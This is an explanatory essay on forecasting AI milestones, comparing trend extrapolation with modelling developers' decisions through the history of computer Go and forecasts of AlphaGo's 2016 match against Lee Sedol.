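# Forecasting AI milestones: extrapolating trends or modelling what developers will do

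## Two ways to forecast an AI milestone

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability. An AI milestone is a dated, checkable achievement, such as beating the best human player at Go or reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster can extrapolate the trend in past performance, or study the organisations able to reach the milestone and predict what they will attempt, fund, schedule and release.

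Both kinds of evidence came up in early 2016 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Users were estimating the chance that AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, would beat the champion Lee Sedol in March. One forecaster argued that DeepMind was unlikely to have chosen such an early date or offered a $1 million prize if it thought its chances were poor. Another, who put those chances at 5%, gave little weight to the company's actions. The same disagreement can arise over any milestone that someone must decide to pursue.

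### Extending a trend

A capability trend is a series of performance measurements over time, and extrapolation means extending that series beyond the data. The forecaster chooses a measure, a period of past data, and a curve to fit to that data. The forecast is the date when the curve reaches the level the milestone requires.

The standard example of a successful extrapolation is chess. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. (Elo measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score.) They extended the plot to the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and got 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception, since most earlier AI forecasts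 did badly. It suggests that the chess forecast succeeded because chess had a widely accepted measure of human performance, while most forecasters had aimed at something as vague as "machine intelligence".

If a program's rating rises by *b* points a year and is *G* points below the target, it will reach the target in *G*/*b* years. A gap of 200 points closes in five years at 40 points a year, and in eight years at 25. If a quantity instead multiplies by a factor *g* each year, the number of years it takes to grow from *x* to a target *L* is log(*L*/*x*) / log(*g*). For example, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI held over $15 billion worth of computing hardware and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would reach a trillion dollars in a little over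 five years, which is how Epoch AI arrived at a date around 2030.

Each choice can change the forecast. A period that includes a burst of progress gives a steeper line than one that leaves it out. The choice of curve matters just as much. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. A straight line through those two points passes 100% in 2025, which is impossible, so the forecaster has to decide where the curve bends. The measure may also be a poor stand-in for the milestone, though in chess the two were nearly the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish the indicator, for which data exist, from the target, which is what the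 forecaster wants to know about.

### Modelling the developer

A developer model is an explicit account of what an organisation will attempt, fund, schedule and release, and why.

1. Will the organisation make a serious attempt, meaning a project with the staff and computing power that the milestone probably needs?
2. What resources will it commit, and for how long?
3. When will it put the system to a public test?
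4. Will it release the system?

The last question matters because an ability can exist for some time before outsiders see it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date it reaches widely used products. They note that a company may hold a system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons.

All four questions call for a theory of how organisations behave, and there is more than one. The political scientist Graham Allison set out three in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), a paper about the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. Allison wrote that most analysts treat a government as a single rational actor. They see an act, look for the goal that would make it a sensible choice, and conclude that the government had that goal.

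His second account treats a government as a collection of large organisations rather than a single actor. These organisations follow standard procedures, which produce most of what the government does on a given day. Leaders can disturb this behaviour but rarely control it, and they can choose only among the options their organisations have prepared. In the third account, leaders with different jobs and stakes disagree and bargain, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

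Pearl Harbor shows how far the accounts can differ. By 7 December 1941 the American fleet commander had received a formal war warning, reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, and several other signals. An analyst who assumed a competent rational actor would have predicted that the fleet would be out of the harbour, aircraft would be patrolling the island, the warning centre would be staffed and the navy would have notified the army. Allison points out that all four predictions fail, and that the navy did the same things on 7 December as it had the day before.

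Allison also used the three accounts to predict when North Vietnam would surrender. Under the rational account, it would surrender once the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits, so bombing should make surrender come sooner. The account based on routines suggested a later date, because armies report their own performance badly and leaders would learn late that they were losing. Under the bargaining account, surrender would come when power in Hanoi shifted towards people who had doubted the war all along, and bombing might help or hurt them. Allison warned that the second and third accounts need far more information about an organisation than the public normally has.

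Allison's accounts of how governments decide extend easily to companies, because he took much of them from economics. His rational model is related to the textbook theory of the firm, and his account of routines draws on studies of how businesses make decisions. None of this is settled theory, though. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein argued that the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of the paper still failed to explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved. The accounts are most useful to a forecaster as a check on the first explanation that comes to mind.

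They explain DeepMind's choice of March in three ways. A rational actor picks an early date because it expects to win. An organisation following its routines may pick a date that fits its publication schedule and the sponsor's calendar. A divided management may settle on March as a compromise between people who wanted publicity quickly and people who wanted more time. The date is strong evidence about how well AlphaGo played only if the first explanation is right.

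According to the account from routines, an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today; in Allison's words, "the best prediction of t+1 is t." This is also extrapolation, but from budgets and habits instead of test scores. A developer model built on routines will therefore often agree with the trend, and the two methods will give different forecasts mainly when the forecaster believes that an organisation is about to do something new.

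### The case for each, and the main objection

The best argument for extrapolation is that a trend reflects the combined effect of many causes, so nobody has to estimate each one separately. Chess ratings rose because hardware got faster, search methods improved and more people worked on the problem, but Russell and Norvig didn't need to know how much each contributed. The method also leaves little room for storytelling, because two people who agree on the measure, the period and the curve will get the same date, even if one of them would prefer another. When that date passes, everyone can see the size of the error. Sarma and colleagues add that such methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, with Moore's law the leading example, and that several independent trends can be checked against one another.

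Moore's law also shows the weakness of extrapolation. It began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip was following a neat curve. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the curve predicted so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into a formal roadmap for the industry. From then on the curve was partly a plan, and its smoothness depended on companies continuing to pay for it. The main objection to extrapolation is that it assumes whatever produced the past slope will carry on, when the slope alone gives no information about whether it will.

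Trends in the inputs to AI are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had been growing very fast, and many people took this as a sign of rapid progress to come. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* pointed out that the same data support the opposite conclusion. If computing power had grown faster than anyone realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than anyone realised, and growth at that rate would reach physical and financial limits sooner.

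A model of what developers will do can reflect a change in effort before the change reaches the data. One example is Epoch AI's projection of when the stock of AI hardware will be worth a trillion dollars. Bigger projects take longer to build, and Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, which moves the date from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes a similar point about market share. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, so it could grow faster than the world supply by taking a larger share. Once the leading laboratories hold most of the supply, they can no longer do this, and their growth has to follow total production more closely. The lead time and the market share are both estimates, and a five-year shift that rests on a best guess deserves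 some suspicion, but a forecaster who looked only at past growth would not have considered either constraint.

An effort-adjusted trend uses parts of both methods, correcting a trend for changes in hardware, data and staff. Much of the practical argument is about how large the correction should be.

The main objection to developer models is that the facts they need are mostly private, and the public facts have too many possible explanations. A company that hires a hundred engineers may be close to a breakthrough, badly behind, or copying a rival. Sarma and colleagues raise this problem about investment. Large spending on AI may be an informed bet that powerful systems are coming, or firms may be spending because falling behind a competitor would be ruinous, whatever they privately expect. A forecaster can therefore build a coherent account of almost any outcome and mistake its coherence for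 evidence.

### Expert intuition, company statements and task difficulty

Asking an expert for a date differs from both methods because the answer alone does not show whether it rests on a trend, a view of the companies or a feeling. The answer can also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The second question adds economic deployment to capability, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Extrapolation and developer models also use expert judgement, in choosing a curve or guessing at a motive, but other people can see where it was used.

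A model of a developer has to explain the dates the company announces, rather than assume they are true. If the company would have announced the same date even if it were two years behind, the announcement carries little information. Spending is harder to fake, but it is not fully independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms with the largest investments often make the boldest claims about timing, so the claims and the budgets reinforce each other.

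Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, makes a different distinction in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), between extrapolation and reasoning from first principles about how difficult a task is. He grants that extrapolation is often better at predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI systems can already do a little. For tasks they cannot do at all, there is no useful trend, and a straight line through scores near zero might put success decades or centuries away. As an example of what extrapolation misses, he cites a table of what AI could and could not do that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table does not include programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation.

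Erdil starts from the human brain instead of a trend, taking it as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough. He takes the brain to perform about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a human's "training" takes roughly 10^24 operations, a figure the largest AI training runs had passed about two years before he wrote. AI developers lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, by Erdil's estimate. He assumes that the total computation needed to find another lies between what developers have already used and 10^45 operations, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. If they have used 10^30, fifteen factors of ten remain. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level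 AI by 2030, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The conclusion depends on the even spread over fifteen orders of magnitude, which Erdil chose because he had no better way to narrow the range. It also assumes a thousandfold increase in computation, which depends partly on how much companies spend. Erdil's method estimates how hard a task is, not whether anyone will attempt it, and he does not discuss how companies make such decisions.

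### Attempt and success

Some milestones cannot happen by accident. Nobody beats a Go champion in a formal match without building a strong program and arranging the match. For a milestone of this kind, and a fixed deadline,

P(milestone) = P(serious attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

By the rules of probability, if a milestone requires a serious attempt, the chance of reaching it is the chance that someone makes one multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they do. The full formula adds a term for success without a serious attempt, which is zero in this case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some laboratory enters a competition by next year, and a 60% chance that it wins if it enters. The chance of a win is then 30%. A forecaster who studied only the trend in performance might report 60%, twice the correct figure, even if they extrapolated the trend correctly.

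Roughly, the developer model estimates the first factor, the chance that a developer tries, and extrapolation estimates the second, the chance that an attempt succeeds. But developers tend to try when their private results look good, so an attempt is more likely to succeed than a project that started on a random date. When DeepMind had already announced the match, the first factor was close to 1, but forecasters on Good Judgment Open still disagreed about whether the announcement should also raise the second.

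The identity helps much less when a milestone may arrive as a by-product. A company that trains a general-purpose system may find that it can pass an exam nobody there was aiming for. The term for success without a dedicated attempt is then no longer zero and may be most of the total.

### Odds, scores and past cases

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a March date was four times as probable if AlphaGo was going to win as if it was going to lose. Odds of 1 to 19 would become 4 to 19, or about 17%. The forecaster who thought the date was informative asked what reasons there were to stay below 25%. Getting from 5% to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of a little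 over six. If DeepMind is treated as a rational actor, a ratio that high is perhaps not absurd, although a company can be confident and mistaken, which lowers the ratio. If the date was set by a publication schedule, the ratio is near 1 and the probability stays at about 5%.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts, so lower is better. AlphaGo won the match, so a forecast of 5% scored (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, and a forecast of 60% scored 0.16. If it had lost, the scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.36. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. A single event is weak evidence of anyone's skill, since a sensible 5% forecast will score badly one time in twenty.

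A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as a starting estimate, and the hard part is deciding which cases count as similar. Allison used a reference class of five wars in his discussion of surrender. The losing side did not give up in any of them at the point where the costs of fighting came to exceed the benefits. This could still happen in the next war, and a common rule of thumb estimates the probability by adding one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives one in seven, or about 14%.

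The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have overrun. For example, a laboratory might promise a system in six months after its last three took ten, eleven and fourteen. Even if the plan is sincere and detailed, and each step looks achievable, the earlier projects are the better guide. A forecaster with no other information should expect the system in about a year.

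## Computer Go before January 2016: when would a program beat the best human?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in May 1997, Go was the obvious next target for game programmers, but it looked much harder. Two months later the *New York Times* suggested that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). By 2011 people were predicting that it would take four to ten years. They could measure the programs' strength and rate of improvement, but they knew very little about who else might join the effort.

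### Ranks and handicap stones

A beginner at Go starts at about 30 kyu, works down to 1 kyu, then climbs through the amateur dan ranks from 1 to about 7. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the top ranks seem to lie closer together than the lower ones. In practice, differences in strength are measured in handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player puts on the board before play begins. One amateur rank is worth about one stone.

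Comparing programs across the years requires a single scale. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, uses the amateur dan scale and counts each professional rank as a third of a stone. This puts a 1-dan professional at 6⅓ and a 9-dan professional, the highest rank, at 9. A handicap of *n* stones counts as *n* − ½, so a program that beats a 9-dan professional after receiving four stones is rated at about 9 − 3½, or 5½ dan. The conversions are rough because rating systems differ between countries and between Go servers, and because the programs ran on anything from a two-core laptop to a supercomputer.

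Until 2006 the best programs were about as strong as an average amateur, according to Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many quick, partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. The new method could use extra processors, which had done little for Go programs in the years before. In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-core supercomputer, took a nine-stone handicap and beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim (Boylston Chess Club, *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress*, 2008). That result puts MoGo at about 1 kyu on the scale above, just below amateur 1-dan.

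### The forecasts

Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, watched MoGo win and worked out how long it would take to close the gap through computing power alone. One of MoGo's programmers had mentioned that with twice the computation, the program beat the original version 63% of the time. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so a whole stone needed four times the computation. At the pace of Moore's law, that would take about four years. Kim thought MoGo would be a hard opponent at eight stones, and eight stones at four years each put the date 32 years away, in 2040. This surprised Hearn, whose intuition had been ten years, and he guessed that better algorithms might shorten the wait by a decade.

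His intuition was much closer than his calculation. His arithmetic was fine, but he assumed that the algorithm would stay the same and that nobody would devote a larger share of the world's computers to Go.

Extrapolating the programs' playing strength worked better than extrapolating their hardware. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay written in the weeks before the Lee Sedol match, reports that Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated playing strength in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage counts the forecast as one year off. A simple calculation gives the same four years. In June 2011 a Go forum thread, *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), reported that two programs had reached 5-dan on KGS, a server where programs play humans and earn ranks. A 5-dan program that gains one stone a year reaches 9-dan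 in four years.

Most other forecasters expected a longer wait. In the same forum thread, a player guessed that better-than-human play was ["maybe 10 years"](*Computers reach 5d on KGS*) away.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. His rate fits Yamashita's four years, but his date is much later. One way to get a decade is to count every professional rank as a full step, which puts ten steps between a 6-dan amateur and a 9-dan professional. If three professional ranks equal one stone, the gap is only three stones, and the same rate gives three years.

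Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, knew Go programs better than almost anyone. In 2014, Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Around then, Coulom told *Wired* that a program was perhaps ten years away from beating the best players without a handicap. Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Brundage cites this answer as evidence that experts disagreed, and points out that nobody had surveyed them properly. Claims that "the experts" expected another decade therefore depend on which experts are quoted.

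Forecasters on Metaculus, then a new prediction site, estimated the chance that a program would beat a top human during 2016. By later accounts, their estimate was about 20% before the news of AlphaGo and much higher afterwards. The 20% is less pessimistic than it looks, because the question covered a single year. Someone who agreed with Bowling's five-year estimate and thought each year equally likely would also have answered 20%.

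### How the choice of period moves the date

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the best collection of data from before AlphaGo. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, but progress was uneven. Until 2000, the winner of a computer tournament called the Ing Cup could play strong young trainees for prizes, with smaller handicaps as the programs improved. The smallest winning handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and did not fall at all over another three years. Part of this unevenness came from the contest's rules, which recorded progress only in steps of two stones.

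A forecaster who extrapolated from the thirteen-stone handicap at the pace of the best year would have predicted that programs would play the trainees on even terms in a little over three years. At the long-run average pace, programs would have taken about thirteen years, and at the pace of the flat years they would never have caught up. The best professionals were about three stones stronger than the trainees.

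The KGS ranks have the same problem over a shorter span. The table's ranks for Zen, a leading program, come from the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), and Brundage's report that a new version briefly ranked around 7-dan in January 2016. The table uses 9-dan as the level of the best humans.

| Period | Change in strength | Stones a year | Date of reaching 9-dan |
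|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2012 | 1-dan to 5-dan | 1.3 | 2015 |
| 2010 to 2012 | 3-dan to 5-dan | 1.0 | 2016 |
| March 2012 to January 2016 | 6-dan to 7-dan | 0.26 | 2023 |
| Grace's long-run rate, from 7-dan in January 2016 | (none) | 1.0 | 2018 |

A forecaster in 2012 would have used the recent, reliable KGS ranks and predicted 2015 or 2016. One in January 2016 would have had four more years of data and made a worse prediction, though neither would have made an obviously bad choice. Errors in the ranks matter too, because at a stone a year, a difference of one rank moves the predicted date by a year. In October 2011, months after the forum thread about 5-dan programs, American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011) described Zen as a 4-dan.

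Go players' own forecasts missed the slowdown. In the 2011 thread, 19 of 30 voters expected a program to hold 6-dan within a year, and Zen was playing at that level by the following March. In the 2012 thread, 22 of 27 voters expected a steady 7-dan within two years, but almost four years later Zen had reached 7-dan only briefly. The voters were probably extending the same trend both times.

Yamashita's forecast deserves less credit than its small error suggests, because two developments he had not predicted roughly cancelled out. The trend he extended slowed down after 2012, which should have made his forecast several years too early. DeepMind then put far more resources into Go than earlier projects had, and made up most of the lost time.

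### What outsiders could know about DeepMind and Facebook

By December 2015 there was already public evidence that large companies were interested in Go. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Late that year, two teams independently trained deep neural networks, layered programs that learn from examples, to choose Go moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained their network on a database of professional games, and it beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without searching ahead. The other team included Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind, who had long experience with computer Go. In December 2014, *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline saying neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players.

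Facebook was also working on Go, on a smaller scale. One or two of its researchers had built a program called darkforest, whose best version rose by two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5-dan on KGS. Go programs were still well short of the best professionals. According to *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* (Martin, 2015), Zen won only one of its four games at a 2015 event, although it received a four-stone handicap against professionals and one of the games was against an amateur.

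The most useful clue may have been what experts said at a gathering in about early 2015. According to Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for games, they generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. In terms of the earlier formula, they thought the chance of success given a serious attempt was fairly high. Coulom's forecast of a decade may have been reasonable on the assumption that nobody would make such an attempt.

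An outsider had to estimate whether anyone would make a serious attempt to beat the best human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 40% chance of a serious attempt in time for 2016, that such an attempt would succeed half the time, and that without one the small teams had a 5% chance of winning. The probability of a win in 2016 is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. Learning that the attempt was under way would raise the estimate to 50%, even if no program had gained a rank in public.

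However, corporate interest had come to nothing before. In October 2007 a former member of the Deep Blue team, then at Microsoft Research Asia, wrote that he was organising a student project to test ideas for a Go machine. If the ideas worked, he wrote, the way would be clear for a full-scale project to beat the best humans. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, passed this on to other Go programmers. His work on Deep Blue, which had beaten the best human at chess, made the Microsoft researcher about as credible as anyone could be, but DeepMind built the winning Go program, eight years later. An acquisition and a few research papers did not prove that DeepMind's interest would go further than Microsoft's.

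The strongest evidence was private. Outsiders did not know how many people DeepMind had assigned to Go, how much hardware they were using, or that its program had already beaten a professional.

### The Fan Hui match and the hardware study

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it published a paper in *Nature*. That day, in a message to Go programmers titled *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Huang (2016) described the match as the program's first win over a professional. Every public forecast made in the three months between the match and the announcement relied on out-of-date information about the best program.

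AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained the system on human games from KGS and then on games it played against itself. In the paper's tests, AlphaGo was stronger with these networks than without them.

DeepMind also ran AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move, and estimated an Elo rating for each version. The smallest version was rated about 2,200 and used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and was rated well over 3,000. By the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should win about 99% of their games. Essentially the same program therefore went from amateur to professional strength by running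 on more hardware.

### Brundage's adjustment for hardware, data and people

Brundage used the hardware study to argue that AlphaGo was less surprising than it seemed. The *Nature* paper's main comparison showed AlphaGo far above Crazy Stone and Zen, but the single-machine version of AlphaGo had eight GPUs, while Crazy Stone had none and slightly fewer CPUs. Brundage estimated that with one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the older programs, and possibly no stronger than the newest Zen. He concluded that Go programs had probably improved on equal hardware, but by much less than the main comparison suggested.

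He made a similar argument about data and people. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of KGS games, though he had not checked what earlier programs had used. DeepMind's team was also much larger than any he knew of in computer Go, and closer in size to Deep Blue's. One should expect some extra progress when a large team of experts works on a problem. He thought the win might still have come a few years earlier than reported performance suggested, but that it was not obvious whether it departed from a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

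Brundage's figures are accurate, with some qualifications. The 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs belonged to the largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, according to computer-go.info. The team size of 15 to 20 is less certain. Brundage took the lower number from a remark by Silver in a DeepMind video and the higher one from the paper's author list, which doesn't show how long each person worked on AlphaGo.

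The comparison with earlier hardware needs more correction. Brundage could find no current Go program running on more than about 36 CPUs, but MoGo had used 800 cores in 2008. Cores and CPUs are not quite the same unit, and AlphaGo had newer chips as well as GPUs, so AlphaGo probably still had far more computing power. Even so, MoGo ran on a supercomputer and still needed a nine-stone handicap against a professional, which suggests that large amounts of hardware were not enough with the algorithms of 2008.

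Constantin, in a 2017 review of progress in deep learning, was not convinced that AlphaGo stood above the trend once hardware and data were accounted for. She suggested that deep learning matters because it turns growth in computing power into better performance. This makes it harder to subtract the effect of hardware from the result, because if a new algorithm makes better use of a thousand processors than the old one did, some of the gain is due to the algorithm. Brundage's comparison at one GPU leaves that part out. A fairer test, which he suggested himself, would have run Crazy Stone or Zen on AlphaGo's full hardware.

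### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

The argument came up again in 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo as evidence for jumps. He had written earlier that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because events turned out more extreme than even he had expected. He thought a theory of smooth progress that can explain AlphaGo only afterwards is not much use for predicting the next surprise.

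He also recalled that the best forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. Other participants found from the records that forecasts on public sites favoured AlphaGo by then, but Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a select group of forecasters, not everyone on those sites. One participant thought the timing made little difference, because the large change of mind had come earlier, with the news about Fan Hui. Bostrom's estimate of a decade supports this, since it shows that an informed reader of the trend in 2014 did not expect a program to beat a professional of any rank on even terms the following year.

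Christiano generally held that large jumps are rare where many capable people are already competing, because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Computer Go before DeepMind lacked that kind of competition. Almost all the programs on Grace's list were made by individuals, pairs or university groups, and winning at Go had little commercial value, so a well-funded newcomer could overtake them all at once. On Christiano's view, the jump in Go is weak evidence about fields where companies already spend heavily.

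Later results fit this explanation fairly well. Uberdude's *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* reports that by mid-2016 Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap. In November its successor, Deep Zen Go, evened its match with Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, at one game each, according to American Go E-Journal's *Deep Zen Go Wins Game 2; Final Game Tuesday Night* (2016). The rest of the field was about a year behind AlphaGo's first professional win, rather than a decade. The comparison is imperfect because Zen's developers could read DeepMind's paper and had new backing from the Japanese company Dwango, so their progress does not show how computer Go would have developed without AlphaGo.

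Both accounts can be partly right, because the published strength of Go programs jumped while their strength for a given amount of effort may have risen much more smoothly. But someone forecasting the date of a win also needs to know how much effort developers will make. Christiano's explanation would have helped a forecaster in 2014 only if it came with a prediction that a company like Google was about to make a serious attempt.

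### Can an adjustment explain anything?

An obvious objection to Brundage's method is that any surprising result has some unusual input behind it, such as more chips, data or people. If the analyst can decide afterwards how much each input was worth, no jump will ever count against the trend.

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) argued that models of progress should account for hardware, data and human effort. It appeared in December 2015, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, but gave no numbers for Go. An adjustment for these inputs can fail a test only if someone has fixed its size beforehand, so it makes sense to check each input separately.

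Grace's report includes a 2008 experiment in which each doubling of computation added something like 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Going from 36 CPUs to the 1,202 used against Fan Hui is about five doublings, or at most 500 points. The older programs were somewhat below 2,200 on DeepMind's scale, and the strongest AlphaGo was well over 3,000, a gap of more than 800. At the rates known in 2013, the extra CPUs explain perhaps half of that gap. The GPUs would explain more, but they are hard to convert into an equivalent number of CPUs. On this crude estimate, a substantial part of the gap is still left for the new networks, the data and the team to explain.

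The adjustment for data held up less well. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had learned entirely by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that in May had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Human games may have helped DeepMind get there sooner, but they were not essential to superhuman play, as Brundage had thought possible.

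Brundage later applied the hardware adjustment to his own forecasts, and it weakened one of his successes, so the adjustment is not just a way of explaining surprises. He had predicted that at the end of 2017 the best AI system would have a median score of 300% to 500% of a professional tester's level across a set of Atari video games. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that a system called Ape-X reached 434%, so the forecast was correct. But Ape-X used a great deal of computing power, and the best result he knew of with resources like those of earlier systems was 223%, below his predicted range. He marked the forecast as true but warned readers that this overstated the progress.

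The objection is strongest for researchers. In 2015 nobody had measured how many stones or Elo points extra researchers would add to a program's strength, and the history of computer Go offered no way to estimate this, since no previous project had been so large. Brundage's 2015 paper suggested counting research years, weighted by quality, or using funding as a substitute. An outsider who tried this for Go would have had to guess how many researchers DeepMind would assign, how long they would stay on the project and how much each would add.

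## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: combining the trend with DeepMind's decisions

On 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and a match against Lee Sedol in March. Forecasters had six weeks to study the five games from October, a detailed paper and DeepMind's decisions, but they did not know how much AlphaGo had improved since those games.

On 5 February, Engadget's *Google's AI will take on the world Go champ live on YouTube* (2016) gave the match dates as 9 to 15 March. A Google DeepMind press release (2016) later set out the terms: five games in Seoul without a handicap, two hours on the clock for each player, and $1 million for the winner. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, while Lee was a 9-dan whom DeepMind called the top player of the past decade.

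### The exchange on Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February and drew 571 forecasters. One of them, Jean-Pierre, was a superforecaster, a title for people with unusually accurate records. He initially gave AlphaGo a 10% chance because he thought it would not improve enough to win even one game. He said he chose 10% instead of 1% only because Lee probably wouldn't get to see any of AlphaGo's practice games.

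He soon lowered his estimate to 5%. He argued that Fan Hui would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had won two informal games against AlphaGo and could have won more. Jean-Pierre gave Lee a 65% to 75% chance of winning 5–0.

A user called WJK kept asking Jean-Pierre why AlphaGo would not close the gap by March, since it was already far ahead of earlier programs and DeepMind's paper described several ways to improve it. Jean-Pierre relied on a video review by the professional Myungwan Kim, who thought AlphaGo had trouble timing its moves and judging how the value of stones changes during a game. Kim also expected its strength to level off unless it played 9-dan professionals. Jean-Pierre added that chess programs took nine years to go from first beating an International Master, a rank below grandmaster, to beating Kasparov, so five months seemed very ambitious to him.

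After discussing the games, WJK considered DeepMind's decisions, pointing to the early date and the $1 million prize. DeepMind could have waited until April or May and used the time to improve AlphaGo. WJK therefore thought the choice of March should raise the estimate significantly, to 25% or more, even if 5% had been right in October.

Jean-Pierre replied, "I don't want to read too much into the DeepMind team's actions." He explained that his starting estimate was closer to 1%, and that his current range of 5% to 10% already allowed for improvement since October. He conceded that he could be making a serious mistake. He never said why DeepMind's choices should count for so little. He had also advised WJK not to copy his forecast, because his recent Brier scores had been much worse than the site's consensus.

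In Good Judgment Open's comments, WJK put similar questions to another superforecaster, who gave AlphaGo an 8% chance. One was whether this person would risk $3 to win $2 on Lee. That bet is favourable if AlphaGo's chance is below 40%, so it should have been easy to accept at 8%. The forecaster agreed that it was a "no-brainer" but would not place it, and added that part of the 8% was "playing the game." A forecaster on a site with a leaderboard can gain a lot by being right when the crowd is wrong, so the 8% may have been lower than this person believed.

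### Go players, crowds and DeepMind

Most Go players agreed with Jean-Pierre. Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to CTV News, he reasoned that AlphaGo had been a few levels below him in October and had not had enough time to improve. He was much less sure about a match a year or two later. Ke Jie, another 9-dan, also expected Lee to win. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, thought Lee would easily beat the October version but said nobody knew how far the program had come since then.

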